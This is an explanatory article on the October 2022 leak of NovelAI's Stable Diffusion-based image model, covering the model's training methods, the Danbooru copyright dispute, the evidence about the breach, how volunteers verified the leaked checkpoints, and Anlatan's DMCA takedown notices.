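# The October 2022 NovelAI breach and the leak of its image model

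## NovelAI and the image model it launched in October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription website for generating stories and pictures with artificial intelligence. Anlatan, a company in Wilmington, Delaware, owns and runs it. On 3 October 2022 Anlatan added an image generator called NovelAI Diffusion. It had built the generator from Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI had released to the public six weeks earlier. Within days someone had taken Anlatan's source code and image models and posted them online, so anyone with suitable software and a good enough graphics card could run them without paying.

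NovelAI began as a text generator, launched on 16 June 2021 according to the company's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024). It had 40,000 users within three months, according to a case study by CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied its computing power and so had an interest in presenting it as a success. Under its chief executive, Eren Doğan, NovelAI made its story model by further training GPT-J, a free language model, on material the company chose. It built its image generator the same way.

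NovelAI's appeal also rested on privacy. On the day the image generator launched, a community manager posting as ainiwaffles opened a discussion thread. A user there who had followed the project from the start said it grew out of anger at how AI Dungeon, an earlier story game, had handled players' private text. NovelAI's founders had promised encryption and no content filter. The launch announcement, which Dataconomy (2022) reproduced, similarly offered subscribers a tool to "visualize your visions without limitations".

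Subscriptions started at $10 a month. Users paid for pictures in an in-house currency, and one subscriber estimated that an ordinary picture cost about five units, or just under one US cent at the top-up price. Subscribers on the highest tier could make unlimited normal-sized pictures. *Image Generation Models*, NovelAI's documentation, describes two versions of the anime model, Curated and Full. Anlatan trained Curated on a smaller set of "cleaner and more focused images". Full had a larger training set and handled what the company calls "cruder concepts" better. A separate model for drawings of animal characters was still in beta. Several people in the thread who already ran Stable Diffusion at home reported that NovelAI's pictures were far better, including the hands.

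### Weights, and why a company keeps them private

An image model of this kind does arithmetic on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a program shows the model examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the results improve. The trained weights contain everything the model has learned, and a checkpoint is a file that stores them. NovelAI's *Image Generation* explains that the company's models start from pure noise and work towards a picture that fits the user's prompt. Anyone who has the checkpoint and software that can read it can do this on another computer, without further help from the people who trained the model.

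Image models are usually trained in two stages, which Tomihira, the head of the Japanese firm AI Picasso, described in slides for a Japanese government panel. Developers first train a base model on hundreds of millions of pairs of images and text, then specialise it with further training, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the first stage does, and it produces a new set of weights that is the same size as the old one but can behave very differently.

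A company that sells access to a fine-tuned model is therefore selling the difference between its weights and the free ones. If it publishes its weights, customers can stop paying, and a competitor can offer the same pictures for less, having spent nothing on the training. The company cannot take the weights back, since every copy works as well as the original. If anything, NovelAI's position was weaker because the base model was already public. Free software for running Stable Diffusion already existed, and thousands of people had it installed.

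On launch day, before any leak, users argued over whether NovelAI should let people run the model at home. When one asked for a home version, another replied that he could not see how it would fit the business, because people would share copies. He was told that Stability AI gave its weights away and still charged for a hosted service, and that most people lacked both the hardware and the knowledge to run a model themselves. A third user objected on principle that it was "very slimy" to train on art and tags that a crowd had put online for free and then lock the result away from that crowd. A subscriber told him to do the work himself if it was worth so little. He answered that NovelAI had not done all the work itself either, since it had started from other people's pictures, tags and base model.

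The comparison with Stability AI seems to be the weak point in the case for release. Stability AI was selling convenience and its brand, whereas NovelAI had little to sell in images beyond a model that drew anime better than the free one. The same user believed that NovelAI's text models were too large for home computers, but that anything built on Stable Diffusion ran easily on ordinary hardware. A great many people could therefore immediately use a stolen copy of the image model. Anlatan has since released the weights of both 2022 anime models itself, after it had retired them and had newer ones to sell.

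### How NovelAI trained the model

NovelAI published the main training figures in an October 2022 post, *The Magic Behind NovelAIDiffusion*. The company used about 5.3 million tagged images, totalling 6 terabytes, and a machine with eight A100s, the Nvidia data-centre processors (GPUs) then in common use for such work. Development took three months. These are the company's own figures, but they are consistent. Six terabytes over 5.3 million files averages a little over a megabyte each, an ordinary size for a digital illustration. Stable Diffusion had been public only since 22 August, but NovelAI wrote in a technical post of 11 October, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*, that it had received the model for research before the public release, which explains the three months of development.

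This was a small training run by the standards of the field. If all eight processors had run day and night for the whole three months, they would have done fewer than 18,000 GPU-hours. NovelAI reports 268,000 GPU-hours on much faster chips for its current model, V5. The training data grew far less than the computing did. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) reports about 6 million images for the third version, which was trained on 256 of Nvidia's newer H100 processors. The tags and a few changes to how Stable Diffusion processes prompts and images probably account for much of what set the 2022 model apart. NovelAI described three such changes in the technical post, along with hypernetworks, which are small add-on networks that alter a model's output without changing its main weights.

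One of NovelAI's changes was to the use of the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image. Stable Diffusion uses an encoder called CLIP, which passes the prompt through a stack of layers, each reworking the output of the layer before. NovelAI took the guidance from the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which the original model uses. Google's image model Imagen had done the same with its own encoder. The reasoning is that CLIP is normally used to compare texts with images, which requires compressing a whole sentence into one short list of numbers. The last layer prepares for that compression and changes the values abruptly, so some detail about which word goes with which may be easier to recover from the layer before.

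NovelAI found that unmodified Stable Diffusion could already use the earlier layer as long as CLIP's final normalisation step, which rescales the values, was still applied. The pictures were slightly less accurate. After training on that layer, the model got better at keeping tags apart. The company tested this with the prompt "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress", which names a singer character with turquoise hair. In many training runs, especially those using the last layer, the red of the dress also coloured her hair and eyes until late in training. NovelAI described what its researchers saw but gave no error rates, so the evidence is fairly thin.

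The company also changed the shape of the training images. A processor handles images in batches, and all the images in a batch must have the same dimensions. Developers commonly met this requirement by cropping every picture to a central square. NovelAI complained that this produced a model that drew people without heads or feet and swords that ran out of the frame. Cropping can also make labels wrong, since a picture of a king tagged "crown" may no longer show the crown if his head is cropped out. Cropping at a random position instead helped only slightly.

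NovelAI's solution, aspect ratio bucketing, sorts the pictures by shape. The program first lists the permitted sizes, or buckets. For each width from 256 to 1,024 pixels, in steps of 64, it takes the greatest height, up to 1,024, that keeps the area within 512 × 768 pixels. It then repeats the process with width and height swapped, removes duplicates and adds a 512 × 512 square. It puts each picture in the bucket with the nearest ratio of width to height and discards pictures too elongated for any bucket. It draws each batch from a single bucket, choosing fuller buckets more often so that those with fewer pictures do not run out early.

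Cropping a portrait drawing 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high to a square removes 250 rows from the top and 250 from the bottom, a third of the picture, very likely including the hair and the feet. NovelAI's scheme instead assigns the drawing to the 512 × 768 bucket, which has the same ratio of width to height, so the program can scale it to fit exactly and cut nothing. Most pictures do not match a bucket exactly, so the program scales them to cover the bucket and trims the excess, usually less than 32 pixels. A 512 × 768 image takes more memory than a 512 × 512 one because it has 50% more pixels, so fewer fit on a processor at a time.

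The remaining change allowed longer prompts. CLIP reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and accepts 77 of them, including a start marker and an end marker, which leaves 75 for the user. That is plenty for a caption but limiting for a long list of tags. NovelAI raised the limit to 225 by encoding prompts in chunks. Its program rounds the prompt's length up to the next multiple of 75, fills the gap with end markers, splits the result into chunks of 75 tokens, encodes each chunk separately and joins the encodings end to end. In training, where the program processes several prompts together, the longest prompt determines the length for all.

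For example, a 160-token prompt needs three chunks of 75 tokens, so the program adds 65 end markers to bring it to 225. The first two chunks hold tokens 1 to 150, and the third holds the last ten tokens followed by the padding. Under the original 75-token limit, the final 85 tokens would have had no effect on the picture. The drawback is that CLIP encodes each chunk separately, so an adjective at the end of one chunk cannot affect how CLIP encodes a noun at the start of the next.

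At each step, Stable Diffusion makes one prediction with the prompt (*c*) and one with an empty prompt (*u*), and exaggerates the difference by a factor *s*, giving *u* + *s*(*c* − *u*). NovelAI's post prints the subtraction the other way round, apparently by mistake, since that would push the picture away from the prompt. The empty prompt must be as long as the full one, so it also needs padding to 225 tokens. Stable Diffusion could make some use of these longer encodings without retraining, and NovelAI varied the prompt length during training so that its model would handle short and long prompts equally well.

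### The dispute over Danbooru

All three changes suited a model that learns from tags, and the tags came from Danbooru. Fanlore's *Danbooru* describes it as an imageboard, running since 2005, that collects anime-style pictures, mostly fan art. Its users label each picture thoroughly with the characters, the artist and other details, which is close to ideal for training an image model. But users copied many of the pictures from Twitter or from Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post their work, and the artists had often not agreed to the copying or the training.

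NovelAI's official Twitter account had named Danbooru as a source of its training images when someone asked. Artists objected that the company was charging for a model trained on their work without their consent. By 5 October Danbooru had published a statement in Japanese saying that it had no affiliation with NovelAI and neither endorsed nor condoned what the company was doing. The statement did little to resolve the artists' objection, because Danbooru did not own most of the pictures and could hardly have given permission on their behalf.

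Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan’s anime community* (2022) reports both sides of the dispute a month later. Virginia Hilton, NovelAI's community manager, attributed the outrage to how accurately the model could imitate anime styles, and thought that many Japanese people regarded the art as a kind of export. Haruka Fukui, an artist in Tokyo, feared that commissions would disappear. She did not intend to sue over personal use, but would consider it if someone made money from her work after she objected. NovelAI was making money, so Hilton's explanation does not really address Fukui's complaint.

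Japanese law favoured the company. Kazuyasu Shiraishi, a partner at the law firm TMI Associates, told Nieman Lab that artists were unlikely to win against AI firms, because a 2018 amendment to the Copyright Act lets developers collect copyrighted material from the internet for machine learning without permission. Whether the developer makes a profit is largely irrelevant. Taichi Kakinuma, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said that publishing a generated picture identical to an existing one may infringe copyright, and that a model trained on a single artist's work is the most likely to produce such a picture. By that reasoning, a model trained on millions of pictures carried less risk of infringement.

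The exception is limited by a proviso in Article 30-4, which withdraws the permission where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Kakinuma, 2023) considers how the proviso would apply to a developer who trains a model on every Disney film so that it can make new films in the Disney style. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the proviso applies. *On the Application of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning* (Matsushita, 2025) argues for a narrow reading, on the grounds that owners can pursue whoever uses an infringing output and so lose nothing if the training itself is lawful. Monolith Law Office also warns that a website's terms of use may contractually forbid what copyright law allows.

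Anlatan, however, is a US company. The Japanese attorney Kosuke Terauchi pointed out in the week of the launch that the United States had no specific rule for machine learning, which left the question to fair use, a doctrine that courts apply case by case. American artists later tested that doctrine in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, the model NovelAI had started from. In *AI and Artists’ IP*, Williams (2024) contrasts the artists' complaint that developers used their work "without consent, credit, or compensation" with the reply that transformative use is not infringement.

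## What the company and other witnesses said about the breach

On 6 October 2022, three days after the image generator launched, NovelAI announced the breach on Twitter and Discord. In later takedown notices, Anlatan confirmed that people were sharing its code and model files. A few journalists and researchers also described the incident, and their accounts differ slightly on the date and on what the intruder attacked. Neither they nor the company named the intruder or explained how the person got in.

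### What the company confirmed

According to reports from the time, the announcement concerned source code, the program text NovelAI's engineers had written. Losing source code is less serious than losing weights, because someone with only the code would still need the training images, the processors and probably some months to produce an equally good model.

Those reports don't make clear whether the announcement also mentioned weights. Some of its wording may survive on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An anonymous user there, stopleakedmodel (2023), in *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出*, attributed the leak of trained models to unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub and "secondary repositories" on 6 October. A repository is an online store of a project's code and its history, and GitHub is the best-known host for repositories.

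This is weak evidence. The user wrote seven months after the event and was evidently campaigning against leaked models, and the site now shows only the post's title. But "secondary repositories" is an odd phrase for an outsider to make up and sounds like a company describing its own systems, so the user may have taken it from the announcement. The mention of trained models could have come from elsewhere, because the leak of the models was public knowledge by May 2023.

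Anlatan was writing about model files by 12 November 2022 at the latest, when it complained in two notices to Google that people were distributing "leaked checkpoint" files. The text of both notices appears in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face thread whose title alleges copyright infringement by a later anime model. Other users there dismissed the accusation as spam and said that Anlatan had sent no notice about that model. Both copied notices concern other people's pages on Google's services, so they do not show that those users were wrong. Readers could check the notices using the reference numbers included from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices.

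A notice to GitHub on 30 November is better evidence, because it comes from GitHub's published archive and the sender swore that it was accurate. In it, Anlatan (2022) accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" and said the original code was in a repository the user was not authorised to access.

In this notice, Anlatan called the leaked material its "proprietary software" and, in the same paragraph, its model and code. The company evidently used "software" to include weights, so the October announcement about software and source code would not have been a denial that the weights had leaked. Anlatan may not yet have known everything that had been taken. It may also have preferred not to advertise that a working copy of its new product was available for free.

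### Accounts from outside the company

The Japanese news site GIGAZINE reported that someone had hacked a GitHub repository. That agrees with the phrase in stopleakedmodel's title, but both may be based on the company's announcement, so they may not be independent.

Andrew Deck reported, in a Rest of World article republished by Nieman Lab, that NovelAI had to pause its service for emergency maintenance after a surge of traffic, largely from Japan and South Korea, and "a hacking incident". He did not attribute this, but he may well have learned it from the company's community manager, Virginia Hilton, whom he had interviewed. He gave no date for the pause and did not separate its two causes. Unexpectedly heavy traffic alone might have taken down a new service, so the pause is poor evidence of how much damage the intruder did.

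Deck also reported that staff were scrambling to hire friends to translate their Twitter and Discord posts. So many people in Japan and South Korea were probably following events through hurried translations or second-hand summaries. This may partly explain why later accounts differ, especially on whether "source code" included the model.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) gives the most specific outside account. The paper, by researchers in Guangzhou, uses the leak to study prices on a Chinese platform for commissioning art. It reports that hackers attacked NovelAI's server on 6 October and released its model and training code. Anyone could then download the material through "a shared seed", which apparently means a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers.

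They cited no source for this, and the same passage misdates the release of Stable Diffusion to March 2022, more than five months too early. Their study did not depend on such details. They grouped the platform's orders by week, so an error of one day would rarely have mattered, and whether the intruder had attacked a server or a repository made no difference to prices. They needed the leak to be sudden and unanticipated by artists in China. Their paper is decent evidence that the model became freely available in early October, but much weaker evidence of what the intruder broke into.

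### Whether the files appeared on 6 or 7 October

A digest by a Japanese researcher dates the torrent to 7 October, a day later than Zhang and colleagues date the release. Time zones could explain the difference. In October Japan is 13 hours ahead of Delaware, where Anlatan is based, so anything posted after 11 a.m. on 6 October in Delaware appeared on 7 October in Japan. But Zhang and colleagues are in Guangzhou, and China is 12 hours ahead of Delaware, so their date would have shifted in much the same way if they had used local time. They may have copied the date from an English-language source.

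None of these accounts gives an hour for the theft, the announcement or the first posting, so the time-zone explanation remains a guess. Both dates could also be correct, if the intruder took the files on 6 October and someone put the torrent online the next day. Zhang and colleagues gave one date for both the attack and the release in a single sentence, but they had no particular reason to separate the two.

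Zhang and colleagues and stopleakedmodel both date the break-in to 6 October, but they may have taken that date from the company's announcement. Anlatan had been developing the image models for about three months, so much of the code, and some version of the weights, must have existed for a while before the launch. The intruder could have had access for weeks and waited until the product was famous, or could have first got in on 6 October.

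### The claim that the files first appeared on 4chan

According to a common account based on community records, someone first posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. 4chan automatically deletes old threads, so the original post, if there was one, would survive only in copies that other people made.

On 30 November, Anlatan complained about a repository with "4chan" in its name and listed 23 copies, all of which also had "4chan" in their names. The copies add almost nothing to the evidence, because GitHub's copying function normally keeps the original name. The name shows only that, by late November, one developer associated this version of the software with 4chan. The developer may have found the files there or followed instructions that somebody else had posted there, but neither would establish that the files appeared on 4chan first.

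An earlier leak could have added to the confusion, since it also involved 4chan and a version of Stable Diffusion. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The database dates the incident to 17 August 2022, five days before the public release and seven weeks before the NovelAI breach. But Stability AI was about to publish its weights anyway, so the leak only made them available a few days early.

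### How the intruder could have reached the weights

Breaking into a GitHub account would not ordinarily be enough to obtain an image model. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, and a Stable Diffusion checkpoint is usually several gigabytes. GitHub offers an extension for large files, but companies commonly store model weights separately from their code.

There are well-known ways to get from a company's code on GitHub to its model weights. When a company starts a new server, a program has to fetch the weights from wherever the company stores them. The program's code contains the address of the store and sometimes, through carelessness, the access key, which an intruder who read the code could also use. Alternatively, the intruder may have had an employee's login that worked for both GitHub and the store. If the phrase "secondary repositories" did come from the company,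 it may refer to the place where Anlatan kept the weights, which would mean that the intruder breached that store as well as GitHub.

Zhang and colleagues described an attack on a server, which would explain the loss of the weights more directly, because a server that generates pictures must have the model on it. But they wrote that the training code also leaked, and such a server does not need that code. The reported losses therefore seem to fit a breach of a code repository and a separate store of weights somewhat better than a breach of a single picture-generating server. The company's access logs could show which systems were breached, but neither Anlatan's notices nor the outside accounts mention any.

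Even less is known about the intruder. Zhang and colleagues wrote of "hackers" in the plural, but they gave no reason to think that several people were involved, or that the culprit was an outsider rather than someone who already had access. Artists and some Stable Diffusion users were angry that week and may have had motives, but no evidence connects either group to the breach. Giving the files away suggests that the intruder was not mainly after money, although a blackmailer might have done the same after a failed attempt.

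None of these accounts mentions a suspect, an arrest or a court case over the break-in. Anlatan's November notices concern people who passed the files on, and the company could find those people without knowing who had taken the files.

It is also unclear whether the intruder accessed users' stories or payment details, which matters because NovelAI had attracted customers by promising to encrypt what they wrote. Neither Nieman Lab nor Zhang and colleagues reported any loss of customer data. Anlatan's notices don't mention any either, but they are copyright complaints, where such a loss would not normally come up. The intruder could have taken the code and weights without touching the customer database, and if private stories had been circulating with the model, some of the many people who downloaded it would probably have noticed.

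## What the leaked files contained and what the code shows

The files people downloaded in October 2022 made up a nearly complete working copy of NovelAI's image generator. The best record of them is an anonymous volunteer's log of attempts to reproduce the paid service at home. The volunteer mentions checkpoints for both anime models, a set of hypernetworks and a separate decoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that turns the model's compressed internal picture into an ordinary image. Evidence that the leak also included code comes from other sources.

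| Material | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints for Full and Curated | The volunteers ran both; Anlatan complained about "leaked checkpoint" files |
| Hypernetworks | The volunteers loaded several |
| Image decoder and configuration files | The volunteers' log |
| Server and development code | Anlatan's takedown notices |
| Training code | Zhang and colleagues, who cited no source |
| Text models | No firm evidence |

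The log covers only images, so it might not have listed NovelAI's story models even if they had leaked. None of these sources gave the collection's size.

Downloaders also distinguished between a first and a second release. According to the log, the Full checkpoint could come from either, so the second release repeated at least some of the first. The rest of its contents are unclear.

### Why a checkpoint could carry malicious code

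A checkpoint should contain only numbers, but in 2022 it could also contain instructions that the computer would run. Developers usually saved checkpoints with PyTorch, a library for training models, which relied on a Python format called pickle. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding saved objects, and a step can call a function. Normally the function does something harmless, such as setting aside memory for a table of weights, but an attacker can instead name one that deletes files or installs other software. The computer runs that function while opening the file.

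Anyone who opened the NovelAI files was therefore trusting the intruder and anyone who had repackaged them since. Most people who ran such models at home used stable-diffusion-webui (the web UI), a free program by the pseudonymous developer AUTOMATIC1111, who signs his code changes as AUTOMATIC. His change *added support for hypernetworks* made the program open every hypernetwork file in a particular folder each time it started, using PyTorch's ordinary loading function. A malicious file could therefore have done damage even if the user never selected it.

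None of the accounts reports malicious code in NovelAI's own files, but the danger was well known. *新闻* ("News"), a page in an anonymous Chinese guide to the web UI, mentions pickle attacks among the worries about a plan to train a model across many volunteers' computers that November. It also reports a separate flaw in the web UI, made public on 14 October, that let outsiders run code on a user's machine. A new version fixed it. AUTOMATIC1111 later added support for safetensors, a checkpoint format that stores the numbers and a description of their arrangement but no instructions to execute.

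### How NovelAI's hypernetworks work

A NovelAI developer known as Kurumuz began working on hypernetworks in 2021, originally to steer the company's text models. When NovelAI received Stable Diffusion for research, its staff first tried a simpler method, training an embedding, which is a short list of numbers that acts like a new word in the prompt. The embedding could not hold enough information, and the model did not generalise well from it. They then tried hypernetworks, which have more capacity to learn.

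A hypernetwork intervenes where the prompt affects the picture. The main part of Stable Diffusion, called the U-net, contains cross-attention layers, each of which computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*.

Every location in the picture has a query, which is a row of the matrix *Q*. Every token in the prompt has a key, a row of *K*, and a value, a row of *V*. The layer works as follows:

1. It scores each token for each location by multiplying the query and the key number by number and adding up the results.
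2. It divides the scores by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a query, because long vectors would otherwise give extreme scores.
3. Softmax converts each location's scores into positive shares that add up to one.
4. The location receives the average of the tokens' values, weighted by those shares.

Suppose the prompt asks for turquoise hair and a red dress, and a location in the hair scores 2 for "turquoise" and 0 for "red". Softmax over just those two tokens gives "turquoise" a share of 88% and "red" 12%. If the keys changed so that both tokens scored 1, each would get 50%, and red would probably start to show in the hair.

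The model normally computes the keys and values from the encoded prompt *c*, as *K* = *cW*ₖ and *V* = *cW*ᵥ, where *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are part of its trained weights. In the web UI's version, a hypernetwork adds two small networks, *h*ₖ and *h*ᵥ, so that *K* = *h*ₖ(*c*)*W*ₖ and *V* = *h*ᵥ(*c*)*W*ᵥ. Changing *K* alters how much each word influences each part of the picture, and changing *V* alters what the word contributes there. The hypernetwork doesn't change the query computation or the main weights, so removing it restores the original model exactly.

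In its post, NovelAI says the networks act on "the k and v vectors", but the web UI applied them one step earlier, to the encoding from which the model computes those vectors. NovelAI may have worded this imprecisely.

In AUTOMATIC's code, each small network has one layer that doubles the number of values and another that reduces it to the original number, and the program adds the result to the input. Stable Diffusion encodes each token as 768 numbers, so a network of that width has about 2.4 million weights and the pair has 4.7 million, compared with roughly 860 million in the U-net. Every layer that takes an input of that width uses the same pair, and a file can include pairs for other widths.

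This version also has no nonlinear step between the two layers, so anything each small network does could be done by editing *W*ₖ or *W*ᵥ directly and adding a constant. The difference is that training can adjust only the few million numbers in the add-on.

Fine-tuning on a couple of dozen pictures can change any weight in the model, which may learn those pictures too closely and get worse at everything else. NovelAI reported that hypernetworks matched or outperformed fine-tuning in some cases, with the clearest advantage when there were few examples. It thought this was because hypernetworks left the original model intact. Hypernetworks could also overfit, especially in the shallow attention layers, so NovelAI penalised those layers during training. It published no scores to support these claims.

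Speed also mattered because NovelAI was selling images by the thousand. Some of the more elaborate hypernetworks were more accurate but slowed the model so much that a larger model without one would have been both faster and better. NovelAI chose a design it considered accurate and fast enough to sell.

The name "hypernetwork" causes some confusion because Ha and colleagues had used it in 2016 for a different method, in which one network produces or modifies the weights of another. NovelAI's small networks modify the data passing through the model without changing its weights.

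### How users tested the files

By 9 October, three days after NovelAI announced the breach, the web UI could load the leaked hypernetworks. Two days later, according to *新闻*, users could also train their own hypernetworks with it. Meanwhile, volunteers were checking whether the leaked checkpoints produced the same pictures as the paid service.

Such a check is possible because an image model's randomness is repeatable. The program starts from noise generated from a number called the seed. With the same seed, prompt, settings and weights, the model should produce almost the same picture, with small differences because different graphics cards round numbers slightly differently.

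On 8 October, someone posted three pictures side by side. One came from the leaked model alone, one from the leaked model with its decoder and some changes to the web UI, and one from NovelAI. Most of the test prompts asked for Asuka Langley, a character from the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*.

The volunteers reported that Full matched, at first only with a sampler (the procedure that removes the noise) that used no new random numbers after the start. With another sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, the pictures differed until 11 October, when the web UI gained an option to generate that noise as NovelAI did. Small variations remained with a more elaborate prompt. Curated matched only partly with either sampler, and the volunteers did not work out why. The log records that tests of two further samplers were under way but gives no results.

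The result for Full is strong evidence that the file was genuine, because it is hard to see how a forger without NovelAI's weights could have matched its pictures closely. A rough resemblance would have proved little, since two models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion can produce similar compositions from the same seed. The volunteers also had to use the text encoder the way NovelAI described in its technical post of 11 October, and they seem to have done so before the post appeared.

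The tests had obvious weaknesses. The log includes only a handful of prompts, and the people who judged the matches by eye were anonymous and wanted the files to work. But anyone with the files and a subscription could repeat the comparison, so a false report would probably not have lasted long.

The partial match for Curated is harder to interpret. The leaked file may have been an earlier or later version than the one on the website, or, as the volunteers suspected, the website may have processed prompts for that model in some way they had missed. The Curated checkpoint seems unlikely to be fake because the same collection included the real Full one.

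The recorded matches do not establish that the hypernetworks were genuine, since the volunteers apparently ran those tests without them. The web UI provides some evidence that they were. It was already loading them as pairs of small networks for *K* and *V* when NovelAI first publicly described that arrangement for its image model, so a hoaxer would have had to guess the design.

By November, volunteers had also worked out how two features of the paid website, Variations and Enhance, operated. Both feed a finished picture back into the model as a starting point, and Enhance enlarges it first. The volunteers may have learned this from leaked server code or by studying the requests that the website sent from their browsers.

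### The dispute over copied code

The web UI's support for hypernetworks led to a dispute between AUTOMATIC1111 and Stability AI, which *新闻* summarises from posts on Reddit, Discord and 4chan. According to a Reddit post, Stability AI's head, Emad Mostaque, accused the developer of stealing code. AUTOMATIC1111 denied it, saying that he had based his work on open research finished long before, that the function in question had been public since 21 December 2021, and that it was NovelAI that had used his code.

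An administrator of the Stable Diffusion community then asked him to remove the hypernetwork support, saying that NovelAI's core developers were certain it had some connection with the leaked source. He refused, arguing that the code was original and that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model. The community banned him from its Discord server. On 13 October the moderators of the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit removed his program from their pinned guide.

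Mostaque explained the ban in a question-and-answer session, which Bryce Drennan transcribed and lightly edited as imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. The session probably took place in mid-October, because Mostaque said NovelAI's technical post had just come out. He called the web UI "wonderful" and said that Stability AI had not tried to have it removed from GitHub. He said he had approved the ban himself after reading messages, some of which the public had not seen, and that AUTOMATIC1111 could appeal but had not.

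Copying was only one of his reasons for the ban. He said that Stability AI could not support leaked models or stolen code in its community, partly because of the legal liability, and he complained about insults. He also said that Stability AI and NovelAI collaborated on code but did not pay each other. Stability AI's own weights had leaked after it gave them to academics, so he had reason to sympathise with NovelAI. The ban is therefore weak evidence that AUTOMATIC1111 copied anything, because a developer could have been banned for supporting a leaked model even if he had written every line himself.

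The code is better evidence, and it counts against AUTOMATIC1111. He titled the change "added support for hypernetworks (???)", and its main new file ends with a ten-line function that nothing in the change calls and that would fail if called. The function computes *K* and *V* with a hypernetwork but returns no result. It looks for the hypernetwork in a place where the rest of the change never puts it, and it refers to a switch for adding random noise to the encoded prompt, which the change does not define. Working code elsewhere performs the same operation under different names.

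He most likely pasted the function from another program as a guide and forgot to delete it. NovelAI's code is the most likely source because he wrote the change after the leak but before the company had published its design. Proving this would require a line-by-line comparison with NovelAI's code, which neither Mostaque's answer nor the summary in *新闻* includes.

AUTOMATIC1111's defence explains some of the matching code. Researchers released the code for latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in December 2021, and he may have been referring to its attention function. NovelAI and the web UI both built on that work, so many of their lines would have matched even if neither had copied the other. But that attention function would hardly explain the hypernetwork lookup or the noise switch.

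He could have worked out some of the design from the leaked hypernetwork files, which show the names and sizes of the layers. They would not have shown directly that the program should add the result to the input, or which network was for *K*, but he might have found that out by experiment. Using stolen files to make a program compatible with them is different from copying stolen source code, though NovelAI had reason to object to either.

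The accusation against NovelAI has firmer, though second-hand, support. According to Mostaque, NovelAI admitted copying some code, removed it as soon as someone pointed this out, and apologised. Mostaque was defending NovelAI at the time, so he had little reason to invent an admission. He did not say which code NovelAI had copied or how much. He contrasted its apology with AUTOMATIC1111's conduct, but by apologising NovelAI also conceded the developer's main point.

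Mostaque described the copied code as AGPL, meaning that it was under the GNU Affero General Public License. One of that licence's conditions is that a company running a modified version of a program as an online service must offer its users the source code. But the web UI had no licence in October 2022, and Mostaque had said earlier in the same answer that it was not open source. *AI Horde’s AGPL3 hordelib receives DMCA take-down from hlky*, by dbzer0, a developer of the AI Horde image-generation project, confirms that the web UI lacked a licence and gives this as the main reason for choosing a different program. AUTOMATIC1111 added the AGPL in January 2023. Mostaque may have been mistaken about the licence, or NovelAI may have copied something that the web UI had itself borrowed from an AGPL project.

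The code had no licence at the time, so NovelAI needed permission from whoever had written the part it copied, unless that part was too small or too purely functional for copyright to protect. GitHub's terms let people read the code and make copies on the site, but AUTOMATIC1111 and the other contributors otherwise kept their copyright. Meeting the AGPL's conditions would not have made NovelAI's copying lawful, because AUTOMATIC1111 had not yet offered the code under that licence.

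## How the files spread and what the company could do about it

Anlatan could not recall the files, so it asked websites to stop helping people get them. In November 2022 it sent at least four takedown notices, which are demands that a website remove material infringing the sender's copyright. Two went to Google, one to Hugging Face and one to GitHub.

### What Anlatan asked websites to remove

Both Google notices, sent on 12 November, concerned notebooks on Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers through a web browser. According to the text copied in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, Anlatan complained in one notice that the notebook's title showed that its owner intended to distribute leaked models. In the other, it said that Google's form would not accept the address of a Colab notebook. Both notices give a Google Drive address for the infringing page instead.

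The notebooks let people without a good graphics card use the model. Colab provided a graphics processor, free within limits, so a notebook that downloaded the leaked checkpoint gave them something close to the paid service.

Lumen, the archive that holds the originals, warns that it doesn't authenticate the notices it receives or judge their claims. Its copies show only what someone using Anlatan's name told Google. But forgery seems unlikely, because Anlatan made a similar complaint to GitHub 18 days later.

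Hugging Face lists a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November 2022. The file is 1.4 kilobytes, or roughly 200 words, so it can hardly have named more than a few pages. In July 2024 this was the only NovelAI notice on the list, although users had by then accused several popular anime models on the site of containing the leaked weights. Anlatan apparently did not pursue those models on Hugging Face, unless it did so privately.

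In its more detailed GitHub notice of 30 November, Anlatan said that the repository's introductory page linked directly to the leaked files, and that one folder contained a copy of its "backend infrastructure called hydra", the software behind its service. It said this was the second time it had caught the same user. Removing the repository would have taken down some of the stolen code and the links to the weights, but not the weights themselves.

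The repository and seven of its 23 copies had "ImageAI" in their names, while the other 16 copies had "NovelAI" in the same place. Copies normally keep the original's name, so the owner probably renamed the repository after most of them had been made. The owner may have done so in response to Anlatan's first complaint. The rest of the name described a version for graphics cards with little memory, which would have widened the audience.

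Anlatan had to list all 23 copies in its notice because GitHub does not automatically disable copies when it takes down the original, according to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*. GitHub also gives users a chance to fix problems first where it can, and according to a note above Anlatan's complaint, it had contacted at least some of the owners. The notice would not have covered new copies made after 30 November.

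### Why notices could not stop the torrent

The DMCA's takedown procedure depends on an intermediary. A website that promptly removes material after a valid notice is generally safe from paying damages for what its users posted, so it has good reason to comply without investigating. With a torrent, no company stores the files. The torrent program divides them into small pieces, and each person downloading them shares the pieces they have while fetching the rest. The files stay available as long as the people connected have every piece between them, even if the person who first shared them has left.

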